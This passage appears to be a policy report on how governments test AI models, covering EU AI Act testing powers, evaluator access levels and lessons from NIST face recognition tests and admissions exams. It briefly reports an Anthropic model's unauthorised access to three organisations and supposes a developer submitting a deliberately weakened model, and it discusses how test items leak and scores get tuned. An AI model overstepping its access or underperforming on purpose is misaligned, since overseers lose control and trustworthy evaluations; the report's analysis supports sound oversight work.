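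An industrial interest can also favour a narrow gap between American and Chinese models, since that is an argument for restricting Chinese models, while a wide gap is an argument for buying American ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised AISI's finding under the line "The cyber-eschaton cometh", a mock announcement of the end of the world (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*).

Anyone can download the Chinese models' weights and repeat part of each comparison, which is an advantage over tests of closed models. But outsiders don't have PortBench, and they can't get the American models with the filters switched off. For V4 Pro, they can repeat most of the tests on which it kept up with Opus 4.6, but they have to trust CAISI's results on two of the three on which it fell well behind. CAISI could publish a retired portion of PortBench so that DeepSeek and others could check the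 scoring.

### Whose results become public

Reports on Chinese models continued after the pause in American publication began in June. NIST lists assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 after that date. It lists no report devoted to a single American model since the joint test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, although the centre has tested other American models since then.

CAISI does publish American models' scores, but as comparisons for Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 assessment shows GPT-5.5 ahead of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on hacking exercises, 70.5% to 65.6%, and Mythos Preview ahead on ExploitBench, 57.2% to 40.7%. Two American rivals could see how they compared in government tests because CAISI had tested a Chinese model. The Kimi K3 assessment was less useful to them, since it averaged the leading American results without naming the models.

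Britain's record is more even, since AISI has published detailed results for American models as well as Chinese ones.

Evaluators may not always have access to public weights. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy of approving online service and the release of weights separately, so a model may reach users without being available to download. A foreign evaluator would then have to send its test items to servers it does not control, with no agreement on access and no guarantee that the items would not be logged.

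## The European Union: a legal power to test and the developer's right to reply

British and American testers need the developer's consent unless a model's weights are public. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, a legal right to test general-purpose AI models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task.

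Until that power took effect in August 2026, the Commission also had to ask developers for access. In May OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had not yet agreed to provide Mythos, according to Agence Europe (2026). Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency before August, Pisonero Hernández reported.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission can start by asking a developer for the technical documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to judge compliance (RGPD, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*).

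*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, evaluate a model in two situations. It may do so when the documents don't settle whether the developer has complied with the Act, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The AI Office must first consult a board of member states. Testing is optional rather than routine, and no model has to pass a Commission test before release.

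*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out the detailed rules. When the European Commission requests access, its decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it and any access the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging, which makes the non-logging guarantee a legal obligation rather than a promise. The Commission would still have to check that the developer had complied, but access to the hosting computers would make that easier. With the weights, it could run the test elsewhere.

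The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider any contracts they had with the developer or its rivals over at least the previous 12 months. Developers may object to an expert who lacks independence or expertise. That is a reasonable protection, but a developer that knows who is testing its model can read the expert's published work and guess what the test contains.

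Article 78 requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only the data they strictly need. It also protects the effectiveness of inspections and audits, which gives the Commission a reason to keep test items secret. Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on product inspections. Before taking a measure, the Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to reply. It must also give reasons for the measure and explain how to challenge it.

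It is less clear whether all these rules cover models before release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models at that stage. But the Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned how far it applies to a company's internal testing. If the exemption covers a finished model awaiting launch, the Commission can't insist on a pre-deployment test, and the legal duty adds least when safeguards are easiest to change.

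### Requests for information, but no known test

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give to external evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reports that some developers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Companies with good contacts in Brussels may therefore have avoided a formal demand that their rivals had to answer.

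The EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents, which were the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. According to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

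Bloomberg then reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So it had not tested either company's model under Article 92, and there is no public sign that it has tested any other company's.

### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

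Evaluators engaged by developers will probably do most of the outside testing under the Act. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of rules that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. Signatories must give these evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards.

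A signatory can skip the external evaluation if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The exemption for comparable models probably helps established developers, which can compare a new model with an older one of their own. The rules on who counts as independent were still unfinished a year after the Code appeared. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified evaluators should be.

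The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral as signatories to the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews (2025). TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was among the first signatories, and the Commission's list does not include DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai.

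Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act, but they can propose another way of showing that they do. Meta could therefore offer its evaluators different terms from OpenAI's, and the Commission would have to decide whether the two were equivalent.

### Three levels of access

Even signatories can disagree about what the Code requires, because its standard of "appropriate" access is not precisely defined. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, matched to the Code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" methods.

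| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, written reasoning, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | Topics covered in training, standing instructions, how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also further training on the tester's data, the probability of each possible next word, the filters' responses | Also settings used in the product, methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
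| AL3 | Also full access to internal calculations and filters | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Actual access often falls short of even the lowest level. The paper reports that external evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and it found no developer that had given anyone more than 20 business days. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. They also receive different kinds of information. OpenAI told METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. That is useful, but much less so than seeing the results. The paper relies on public documents, so some companies may give more access than they disclose.

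A common standard would make scores easier to compare. Suppose two models can each solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks. One developer supplies a helpful-only version, and the other supplies only its public version, which refuses a quarter of the tasks at random. The second model will score 45%, and a reader could mistake the 15-point gap for a difference in ability.

Access also affects precision. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 70% of the time, a tester who asks it 100 times gets an estimate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can often read the 70% from one reply. This saves a lot of time on short questions but helps little with hacking tasks that take thousands of steps.

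Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now without much security risk. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL3 for large jumps in ability or when the decision to release depends on the result. But they also let companies choose different levels for different releases, according to their own priorities, which would undo much of the gain in comparability. To compare companies fairly, the Commission would have to set one level for all models of similar capability and publish it beside each score. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to specify the access in each decision, but not to set the same terms for every company.

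The paper acknowledges, however, that the model may change so much in twenty business days that the tested version no longer matches the released one.

### A fine based on secret test items

Suppose the AI Office finds that a model is far better at hacking than its developer had reported, and proposes a fine for inadequate risk assessment. The fine can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer will want to see the test tasks, since some may be faulty. If the Commission made the developer switch off logging to protect the test, the developer will have no record of its own and will find it harder to contest the finding.

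The implementing regulation gives the developer access to the Commission's file, but only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. What the developer can see depends on who views the file on its behalf. The developer has at least 21 days to reply to those findings, in no more than 50 pages.

| Who is looking | What they can see |
|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts removed |
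| Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts | Documents on the file without redactions, except in special cases, and they may not pass them on |
| Nobody on the developer's side | The Commission's internal documents, unless it discloses them to prove its case |

The regulation doesn't mention test items. If the AI Office wrote them, it could call them internal documents and withhold them all. But if the findings cite them, the developer is entitled to at least a redacted version. The regulation also forbids anyone who gets documents this way from using them outside the case or related proceedings, so a developer could not lawfully train a model on the test items.

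The Commission has long used similar methods in competition cases, where the evidence often includes a rival's prices or plans. Outside lawyers and economists study the confidential documents in a closed "data room", and their client gets a redacted version. EU courts have also dealt with evidence that governments want to keep secret for security reasons. In 2013, in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a sanctions list, the Court of Justice held that an authority might provide a summary instead, but that judges must then consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because the accused could not answer it. The Commission could therefore be allowed to withhold its test items and still lose the case because judges gave the test results less weight.

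A summary would often not give a developer enough detail to find a fault in the test. A developer told only that "the model broke into a simulated company network" couldn't tell whether the network was set up properly. Outside experts could find out, but they might need to run the task again, and running it on the developer's servers would reveal the task to the developer. The regulation allows disclosure on the Commission's premises, where experts could rerun the task on a copy of the model if the Commission had obtained the weights.

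Finding the experts may be harder. People who can judge a hacking test often work for AI companies, and they can't forget what they have seen. The regulation doesn't forbid experts to join the developer or a competitor after the investigation, but those who do so within three years must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents.

The Commission could reduce the exposure by showing the experts only a random sample of the test items. If 20 of 200 items are faulty, experts who examine 40 have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item, though they must also recognise the fault. The AI Office could then retire those 40 and keep the other 160 secret. The developer might reasonably ask to see more if the experts found several faults, and a court might not accept a sample at all.

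Developers would also benefit from a chance to correct mistakes earlier. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends letting companies correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. The AI Office could give developers that chance before it drafts its findings, by telling them which tools, settings and model version it used. Sharing these details would not reveal the test items.

This conflict may not arise often, because the Act sets no maximum score for dangerous abilities, and the Commission does not need to rely on any test item to fine a company for withholding documents or refusing access.

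### Equal duties and guarded cooperation

A legal duty makes access to models for testing much more equal across developers. Meta can't avoid the Commission's testers by refusing to sign the Code, and Anthropic can't withhold a model on the EU market when OpenAI would have handed over a similar one. Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe have the same obligations as American ones.

How equally the Commission treats developers in practice depends on which ones it chooses to test and whether it has the staff to test them. In 2026 only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on safety. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups complained that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

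Developers may also become less forthcoming. Anthropic gave British and American testers a record of its safeguards' known weaknesses, and a company might hesitate to give such a record to an authority that could use it to justify a fine. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €30 billion would be €900 million. If the danger is urgent and a breach seems likely, the Commission can block a model even before opening formal proceedings. Outside evaluators also have a reason for caution, because anyone who volunteers documents for a case agrees that the accused developer may get access to them under the regulation's rules.

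The Commission's tone has already hardened. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the supervision before August as "very cooperative". In September a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The duty seems worth having despite this drawback, at least for deciding who must give access and on what terms. Voluntary cooperation produces more detailed advice, but it can't make a reluctant company take part. The Act leaves some room for voluntary cooperation, because the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before demanding documents or access. Developers would probably speak more freely in that dialogue if the staff who helped them fix weaknesses did not also prepare cases against them. However, an office with 40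 safety staff would find it hard to keep the two groups apart.

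## NIST's face recognition tests: hidden data, open entry and published scores

Companies that make face recognition software give working copies of it to NIST, the parent agency of the original US AI Safety Institute, for testing. This avoids most of the disputes about access and logging that arise with AI models. NIST called the programme the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) from 1999 to 2023, then split it into FRTE, which tests whether software can recognise people, and FATE, which covers related tasks such as estimating someone's age.

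NIST runs two main recognition tests. In the 1:1 test, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. In the 1:N test, it searches a collection of N people, such as a police database, for the person in a photograph. The software turns each photograph into a template, a set of numbers describing the face, and gives each pair of templates a similarity score.

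### How NIST runs software it can't read

Every vendor, new or returning, starts with the same public specification of what its software must do. One version, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023), allows a median of 1.5 seconds to turn a photograph into a template on one processor core, and a ten-thousandth of a second to compare two templates.

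Every vendor then runs its software on a small validation package and sends NIST the results with the software. NIST repeats the run, and any difference in the results suggests a problem with the installation. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2019) that the package's only purpose is to catch such problems. The validation images don't necessarily resemble the test images and are no use for training.

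NIST receives only compiled code, which a computer can run but people can't easily read. Grother and Ngan's (2017) evaluation plan, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) (Ongoing) Still Face 1:1 Verification*, forbids licence checks and limits on how many machines can run the software, so anyone could use NIST's copy if it leaked. In return, NIST agrees in its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* to treat the software as confidential business information, use it only for the agreed test and give it to nobody else without permission.

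Because the software runs on NIST's computers, the vendor never receives the test photographs. The software may not contact a server, write to a file or retain data from one photograph to the next. If NIST detects an attempt to contact a server, it stops all tests for that company, deletes the company's reports and may publicize the violation. AISI, by contrast, has to rely on developers' promises not to log its prompts.

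NIST tests with photographs from government agencies. For a 2019 study, the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI provided 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images included police mugshots, visa photographs and pictures taken at the border. NIST tells vendors what kinds of images to expect and points them to public samples of some kinds, but it supplies no training images.

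### Who may enter

Any organisation in the world can enter NIST's tests for free, including universities and companies with only a prototype. Entrants can't be anonymous, and they need their own email domain and a real web presence. The vendor Neurotechnology reports that the 1:1 results list 451 algorithms, one per developer.

NIST tests face recognition algorithms from American, Chinese and Russian developers using the same procedure. A March 2020 edition of the results, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020), covers entries from Intel's research group, Lomonosov Moscow State University and the Chinese company SenseTime. CAISI, by contrast, gets Chinese language models on different terms from American ones.

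Open entry also lets unknown companies compete. TrueSight Laboratories, an American developer, rose high in the 1:N rankings in September 2026, soon after a strong first result in the 1:1 test. Singal calls the company a "mystery" in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (2026).

NIST has since narrowed entry a little. New entrants to the 1:N test must first reach a minimum accuracy in the 1:1 test, according to Singal's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (2026). The rule excludes weak newcomers, but a small company can still qualify by doing well in the 1:1 test, which is open to it. The White House's AI framework gives small developers no comparable way to qualify.

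### False matches and false non-matches

A false match occurs when the software accepts photographs of two different people as the same person. A false non-match occurs when it fails to match two photographs of one person. Both depend on the threshold, the similarity score at which the software declares a match.

Suppose NIST tests a face matcher on a million pairs of photographs that show two different people and 100,000 pairs that show the same person.

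| Threshold | Different people accepted | False match rate | Same person rejected | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.0001 | 200 | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.00001 | 300 | 0.3% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.000001 | 600 | 0.6% |

At a threshold of 0.6, the false match rate is 10 in a million (0.00001), and the false non-match rate is 300 in 100,000 (0.003). A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but rejects more legitimate users, so a vendor could make either error rate look small by its choice of threshold. To prevent this, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to produce the same overall false match rate, such as 0.00001, and then compares the false non-match rates.

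Tests of AI safeguards have the same problem. A filter that blocks more harmful requests usually blocks more innocent ones too, so a comparison that counts only harmful requests favours the company whose filter blocks more. If developers let testers change the settings, testers could adjust each filter to block the same share of innocent requests, then compare how many harmful ones each blocks.

NIST publishes the results under each developer's name, with a leaderboard and a report card for each algorithm. It breaks down errors by type of image, sex, age and region of birth, and also reports speed and memory use. Rivals and customers can read these results too, so vendors don't need weekly meetings with officials to learn them. Nearly all the figures are totals over large groups of photographs, so a vendor can see where its software is weak without seeing the images.

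Some tests give developers private feedback before results are published. In NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), each developer could submit one algorithm, receive a report card and then submit up to two more before the public report. Every developer that entered the first round got the same chance to improve, but a company that joined only for the second round missed it.

### What a vendor learns by entering again

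A vendor may submit one algorithm to each main test every four months. Grother and colleagues say this rule is meant to save computing time and "to limit the rate at which developers can tune to the test data".

Some companies have entered many times. Neurotechnology's entry is numbered 021, which makes it the company's 22nd, because NIST numbers each company's submissions from 000. The identity company Entrust is newer to the test. Its third algorithm under the Onfido name ranked 178th in one category in January 2026, up from 289th for the previous one, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*.

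Developers who enter repeatedly gain very little from luck, because the test is so large. If a matcher's underlying false non-match rate is 0.3%, and NIST tests it on a million independent same-person pairs, chance typically moves the result by about 0.005 percentage points. On a 200-item hacking test, chance typically moves the result by about 3.5 points. The best of 22 equally good matchers would score about 0.29%. That difference of a hundredth of a point could still decide a place near the top of the rankings, where Singal reports narrowing gaps in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (2026).

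The submission limit also makes it impractical to reconstruct hidden answers from repeated scores. The contestant in Blum and Hardt's example needed 100 submissions, which would take 33 years at one every four months. A vendor could submit more often by entering through subsidiaries, because NIST's identity checks make it harder to invent a company but wouldn't stop a group that owns several real ones.

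NIST's publication rules also make it harder for developers to hide poor results. Its main pages cover a developer's two most recent algorithms, even if an older one did better, and earlier results stay in a public archive. A company can withdraw without leaving a record only before NIST receives its software. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, the scores of unreleased variants stayed private. A state evaluator could easily copy NIST's rules by numbering every official attempt and publishing the latest result, good or bad, once the model is on sale.

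Vendors that enter repeatedly can still learn which kinds of photographs affect their scores. A company that does badly on pictures from border kiosks can collect similar pictures and train on them. This makes its software better at border kiosks, which that part of the test measures, but perhaps no better in a shop or at a football ground. In 2019 NIST began ranking algorithms by their average position across several sets of images, so that a vendor gained less from specialising in one.

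NIST also changes the photographs. It replaced its mugshots in 2019 and suspended testing until 8 September 2025 to upgrade its computers and add new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. It normally runs each developer's two latest algorithms on any new set. Software tuned too closely to the old photographs should lose some of its lead, and the vendor can't adjust it first because NIST already has the copy it will test.

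The old mugshot set also had so many wrong identity labels that false non-match rates fell substantially when NIST replaced it. Vendors could not have checked the labels, because they never saw the photographs. The errors made every vendor's software look less accurate than it was, though not necessarily by the same amount.

### Whether the tested version is the one on sale

NIST's agreement allows vendors to submit software that is neither in use nor commercially available. The Security Industry Association points out in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that many entries are at an early stage of development, so a poor score may belong to a prototype that no customer will ever use. A vendor could also enter a slow, accurate version and sell a faster, less accurate one.

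Vendors advertise their results, so they have a strong reason to submit their best version. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security announced "top performance" in the 1:N test and said this reaffirmed its leadership. Under the agreement, vendors who use their results must state that these "do not constitute an endorsement" by NIST. A buyer can't tell from that warning whether the product contains the tested algorithm.

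The published speed and memory figures help a little, since a buyer can notice if the product runs much faster than the version NIST tested. NIST also advises owners of face recognition systems to measure their software's accuracy on their own images. That is good advice for a border agency, but few buyers of an AI model could repeat a government's test of the model's hacking ability. An evaluator of AI models would do better to record a digital fingerprint of the model it tested and compare it with the released version's.

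### The 2019 study of demographic differences

In December 2019 NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study of 189 algorithms from 99 developers. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the better-quality photographs, false matches were most common among people from East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. False matches were two to five times as common among women as among men.

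The industry association replied that the errors were still rare. In one of NIST's examples, the false match rate was 0.1% for black women, ten times the rate for white men. The reply is fair for unlocking a phone, where the software makes one comparison, but much weaker for searching a large database. Suppose an algorithm has a false match rate (FMR) of 0.000003 in one group and 0.0003 in another, and searches 10,000 people from the same group for someone who isn't there. If it makes 10,000 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − FMR)^10,000, or about 3% for the first group and 95% for the second. Some search algorithms work differently and need separate tests.

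The study gave vendors useful information without showing them the test photographs. A company could look up its algorithm in more than 1,200 pages of charts, see which groups it handled badly and collect its own photographs of people in those groups for training. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters. NIST also named developers, including Idemia, NEC and Toshiba, whose search algorithms had stable false match rates across groups. Competitors therefore learned that the problem could be solved, and they could study Idemia's method, which the company had described publicly.

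Patrick Grother, who leads this work at NIST, told AFCEA, a defence technology association, that seeing a rival do much better could prompt developers to rethink their software. Overall accuracy shows signs of this. Biometric Update reports that the vendor Paravision cut its errors by between 7% and 67%, depending on the test, from one generation of its software to the next. But Paravision also had commercial reasons to improve, so the figures don't isolate the effect of NIST's reports.

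The evidence that publication repaired the demographic differences is weaker. NIST had been giving developers figures on them since 2017, but by 2019 it could say only that repairs "may have happened in some cases". It thought developers cared mainly about reducing false non-matches overall, and it planned to report results in a way that would push them towards equal false match rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now gives each algorithm's lowest and highest false match rates across 50 groups, defined by region of birth, age and sex, and the ratio between the two rates. The differences persisted in September 2026, according to Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026). Publishing faults lets vendors repair them, but vendors seem to work harder on the errors that determine their rank.

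### Why AI models are harder to test this way

Face recognition algorithms are much smaller than the leading AI models. The largest of the first three entries in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) came with about 190 megabytes of data, and NIST later stopped accepting algorithms that needed graphics processors. The leading AI models need clusters of specialised chips, and their owners rarely let the weights leave their control. A face recognition vendor also risks losing its product if NIST's copy leaks, but a stolen frontier model would be worth far more and could help whoever obtained it attack computer networks.

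The task is also fixed. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and NIST usually knows which. Unlike AI testers, NIST doesn't need to find the right prompt, supply tools or decide how long a model may reason before answering. It can also block a matcher's internet access without affecting its accuracy, whereas an AI agent often performs worse offline.

Fresh test material is also easier to find for faces. Governments already photograph travellers and visa applicants every day, and NIST can reuse those pictures. No other work produces thousands of new tasks on biological weapons as a by-product, so AI evaluators will probably have to use smaller tests and guard each item more carefully.

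Face recognition vendors want high scores, and their customers want accurate software. NIST's rules are designed to catch companies that try to look better than they are. The rules offer less protection against a developer that wants its model to look weak, because it could submit a deliberately weakened version, which NIST would accept as a prototype.

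## Admissions exams: published questions, stolen questions and comparable scores

NIST never shows vendors its test photographs, but people who take admissions exams in New York have had the right to see the questions afterwards since January 1980, when the state's "truth-in-testing" law took effect. Within 30 days of releasing results, a test maker must send the state every question that counted towards the score, the accepted answers and the scoring rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of test contents*. These become public records. Candidates can also buy a copy of the questions and their own marked answers for no more than the cost of producing it.

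Supporters of such laws argue that students can learn from their mistakes and challenge wrong or biased answers (Education Week, 1990). The College Board, which sponsors the SAT, an entrance exam for American universities, lobbied against the law. So did the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which writes the SAT. The test makers mainly objected that they could not reuse a form, meaning one complete version of an exam, after its publication.

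### Errors that students found

In October 1980, 830,000 students took the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer*. One question asked how many faces a solid has if it is made by joining two pyramids. ETS's answer was seven, but Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, answered five, because two pairs of faces line up and become single faces, as Math Lair's *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT* explains. ETS changed almost 250,000 scores.

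In *Pyramid Power*, an ETS report, Wainer (1981) analysed the answers of almost all those students and concluded that even detailed statistics would not have revealed the mistake. Statistical checks usually flag questions that strong candidates miss more often than weak ones, so they can fail if most strong candidates make the same mistake as the examiners.

The College Board made disclosure of test questions its national policy in March 1981, after students in Florida and New York found errors that led to higher scores for some 269,000 people, according to Heard (1981), in *California Adopts Disclosure Law for Standdardized Test*. The fourth error in two years was found a year later, in an SAT question that asked how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. The intended answer was three. The correct answer is four, because the centre of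 the small circle travels around a path with four times its own radius, but four wasn't among the options. Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982) reports that three students proved this separately. Only those three of the 300,000 candidates are known to have objected, so disclosure seems to have worked partly because so many people could check the questions.

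### What publication cost

Heard reports that ETS began writing up to ten new SAT forms a year instead of six or seven. *Test-Makers File Challenge to N.Y. Disclosure Law* (Walsh, 1990) reports that by 1990 each replacement form cost more than $300,000. At that price, three or four extra forms would cost about a dollar for each of the roughly one million students who took the SAT in a year.

The College Board offered the exam on only four dates a year in New York, compared with six elsewhere, and blamed the law. Blair Horner of the New York Public Interest Research Group told Walsh that the test makers had cut the dates "to punish the state". FairTest, which campaigns against the test makers, reported in *Exam Makers Sue To Dismantle Truth-In-Testing* that they made millions by selling collections of disclosed exams, which would have helped offset the cost.

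The cost argument is stronger for exams with few candidates. New York's law reflects this by requiring disclosure of GRE subject tests only once every three, five or eight years, with the longest interval for the tests that the fewest New Yorkers take.

### The medical colleges' copyright case

The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which sponsors the Medical College Admission Test (MCAT), sued New York in 1979. It argued that the law conflicted with its federal copyright and that the material for medical exam questions can run out.

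The central issue in *Association of American Medical Colleges v. Cuomo* (1991) was "fair use", the rule that allows some copying without the owner's consent. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit weighed four factors. The disclosure law's public purpose favoured the state, while the secrecy of the questions and the large amount disclosed favoured the AAMC. The fourth factor, damage to the exam's value, was still in dispute. A lower court had decided that the AAMC could never reuse a disclosed question, but Walter Haney, an education researcher at Boston College, had testified that reuse was conceivable and that statistical adjustments could correct the scores.

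The appeals court reversed the ruling and sent the case back to the lower court to settle those facts, but kept the MCAT exempt in the meantime. It also thought the state's aims might justify "some accommodation by the copyright owner". Judge Mahoney went further, arguing that a state could demand limited disclosure from anyone who wanted to run such an exam there.

As a compromise, the law now requires the AAMC to file one used form every four years. McCurn (1995) reached a similar compromise for other exams in *College Entrance Examination Board v. Pataki*. His order required the College Board to disclose up to four SAT forms a year and let it keep any others secret, as long as candidates knew beforehand whether their form would be disclosed.

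### How Kaplan memorised the computerised GRE

Coaching companies have an incentive to collect live exam questions. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Ass'n of Am. Med. Colls. v. Mikaelian*, the owner of one such company took the MCAT eight times, and the AAMC's case against him concerned 879 questions in his firm's practice material.

Computer-based exams made it easier to collect questions from people who had already taken them. In November 1993 ETS introduced an adaptive version of the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. The computer chose each question based on how well the candidate had done so far, which made the exam about half as long as the paper one. ETS offered it almost every day, so early candidates could tell later ones which questions they had seen.

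ETS maintained that selecting questions individually for each test-taker would protect the questions. Two of its test developers had warned a year before the launch that groups might memorise parts of the pool and combine them, according to FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*, which draws on court papers. In May 1994 ETS assured a New York Senate committee that it was using many pools of questions at once. In fact it used a single pool until September and then replaced it with another.

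In the second half of 1994, 22 employees of Kaplan, the world's largest test preparation company, took the exam and compiled about 200 questions from memory, according to the federal judge's opinion in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd* (Motz, 1997). The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) reports that this was 70% to 80% of the questions in use, which implies a pool of fewer than 300.

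Kaplan gave ETS the list in December. ETS thanked the company, suspended the computerised exam for a week, offered it less often in 1995 and began rotating several pools of questions. It also sued Kaplan for copyright infringement, breach of contract, fraud and unauthorised access to stored electronic communications.

Motz let only the copyright claim go to trial. He thought Kaplan would have done nothing wrong if it had only told ETS about the flaw. But it had also hired a public relations firm, written to the deans of 80 colleges to question ETS's repairs, and advertised its own research skills. A jury could find that Kaplan was behind in preparing courses for adaptive exams and wanted to delay the exams. The two sides settled in January 1998. Kaplan paid $150,000 and promised not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged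 Misuse of Test Questions*).

Kaplan's finding was correct and ETS improved the exam because of it, even though Kaplan's motives were mixed. Evaluators of AI models will probably also get some of their best criticism from companies with a commercial interest in the results, so they need a private channel for receiving it. A developer wouldn't have to send 22 people to collect the questions, as Kaplan did, because it normally receives them as prompts to its model.

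### Limiting how often a question appears

After the Kaplan episode, test makers said they had begun using much larger question pools, according to FairTest's *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability*. Suppose each candidate sees a random fifth of a pool. The chance that at least one of *k* candidates has seen a given question is 1 − 0.8^*k*. If the test maker divides candidates at random among five such pools, only 4% of them see each question, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.96^*k*.

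| Candidates working together | Share of all questions seen, one pool | Share of all questions seen, five pools |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 18% |
| 10 | 89% | 34% |
| 22 | 99% | 59% |
| 100 | Nearly all | 98% |

People forget much of what they see, so these are upper limits. Even five pools only slow down an organised group, so test makers also retire questions after a period of use.

In an adaptive exam, the computer picks the question that will measure the candidate best, so a few very good questions come up very often. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security* describes an early remedy, in which the computer picks among the four best questions with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, from best to fourth best. A question that ranks first for 60% of candidates would still be shown to at least 24% of all candidates.

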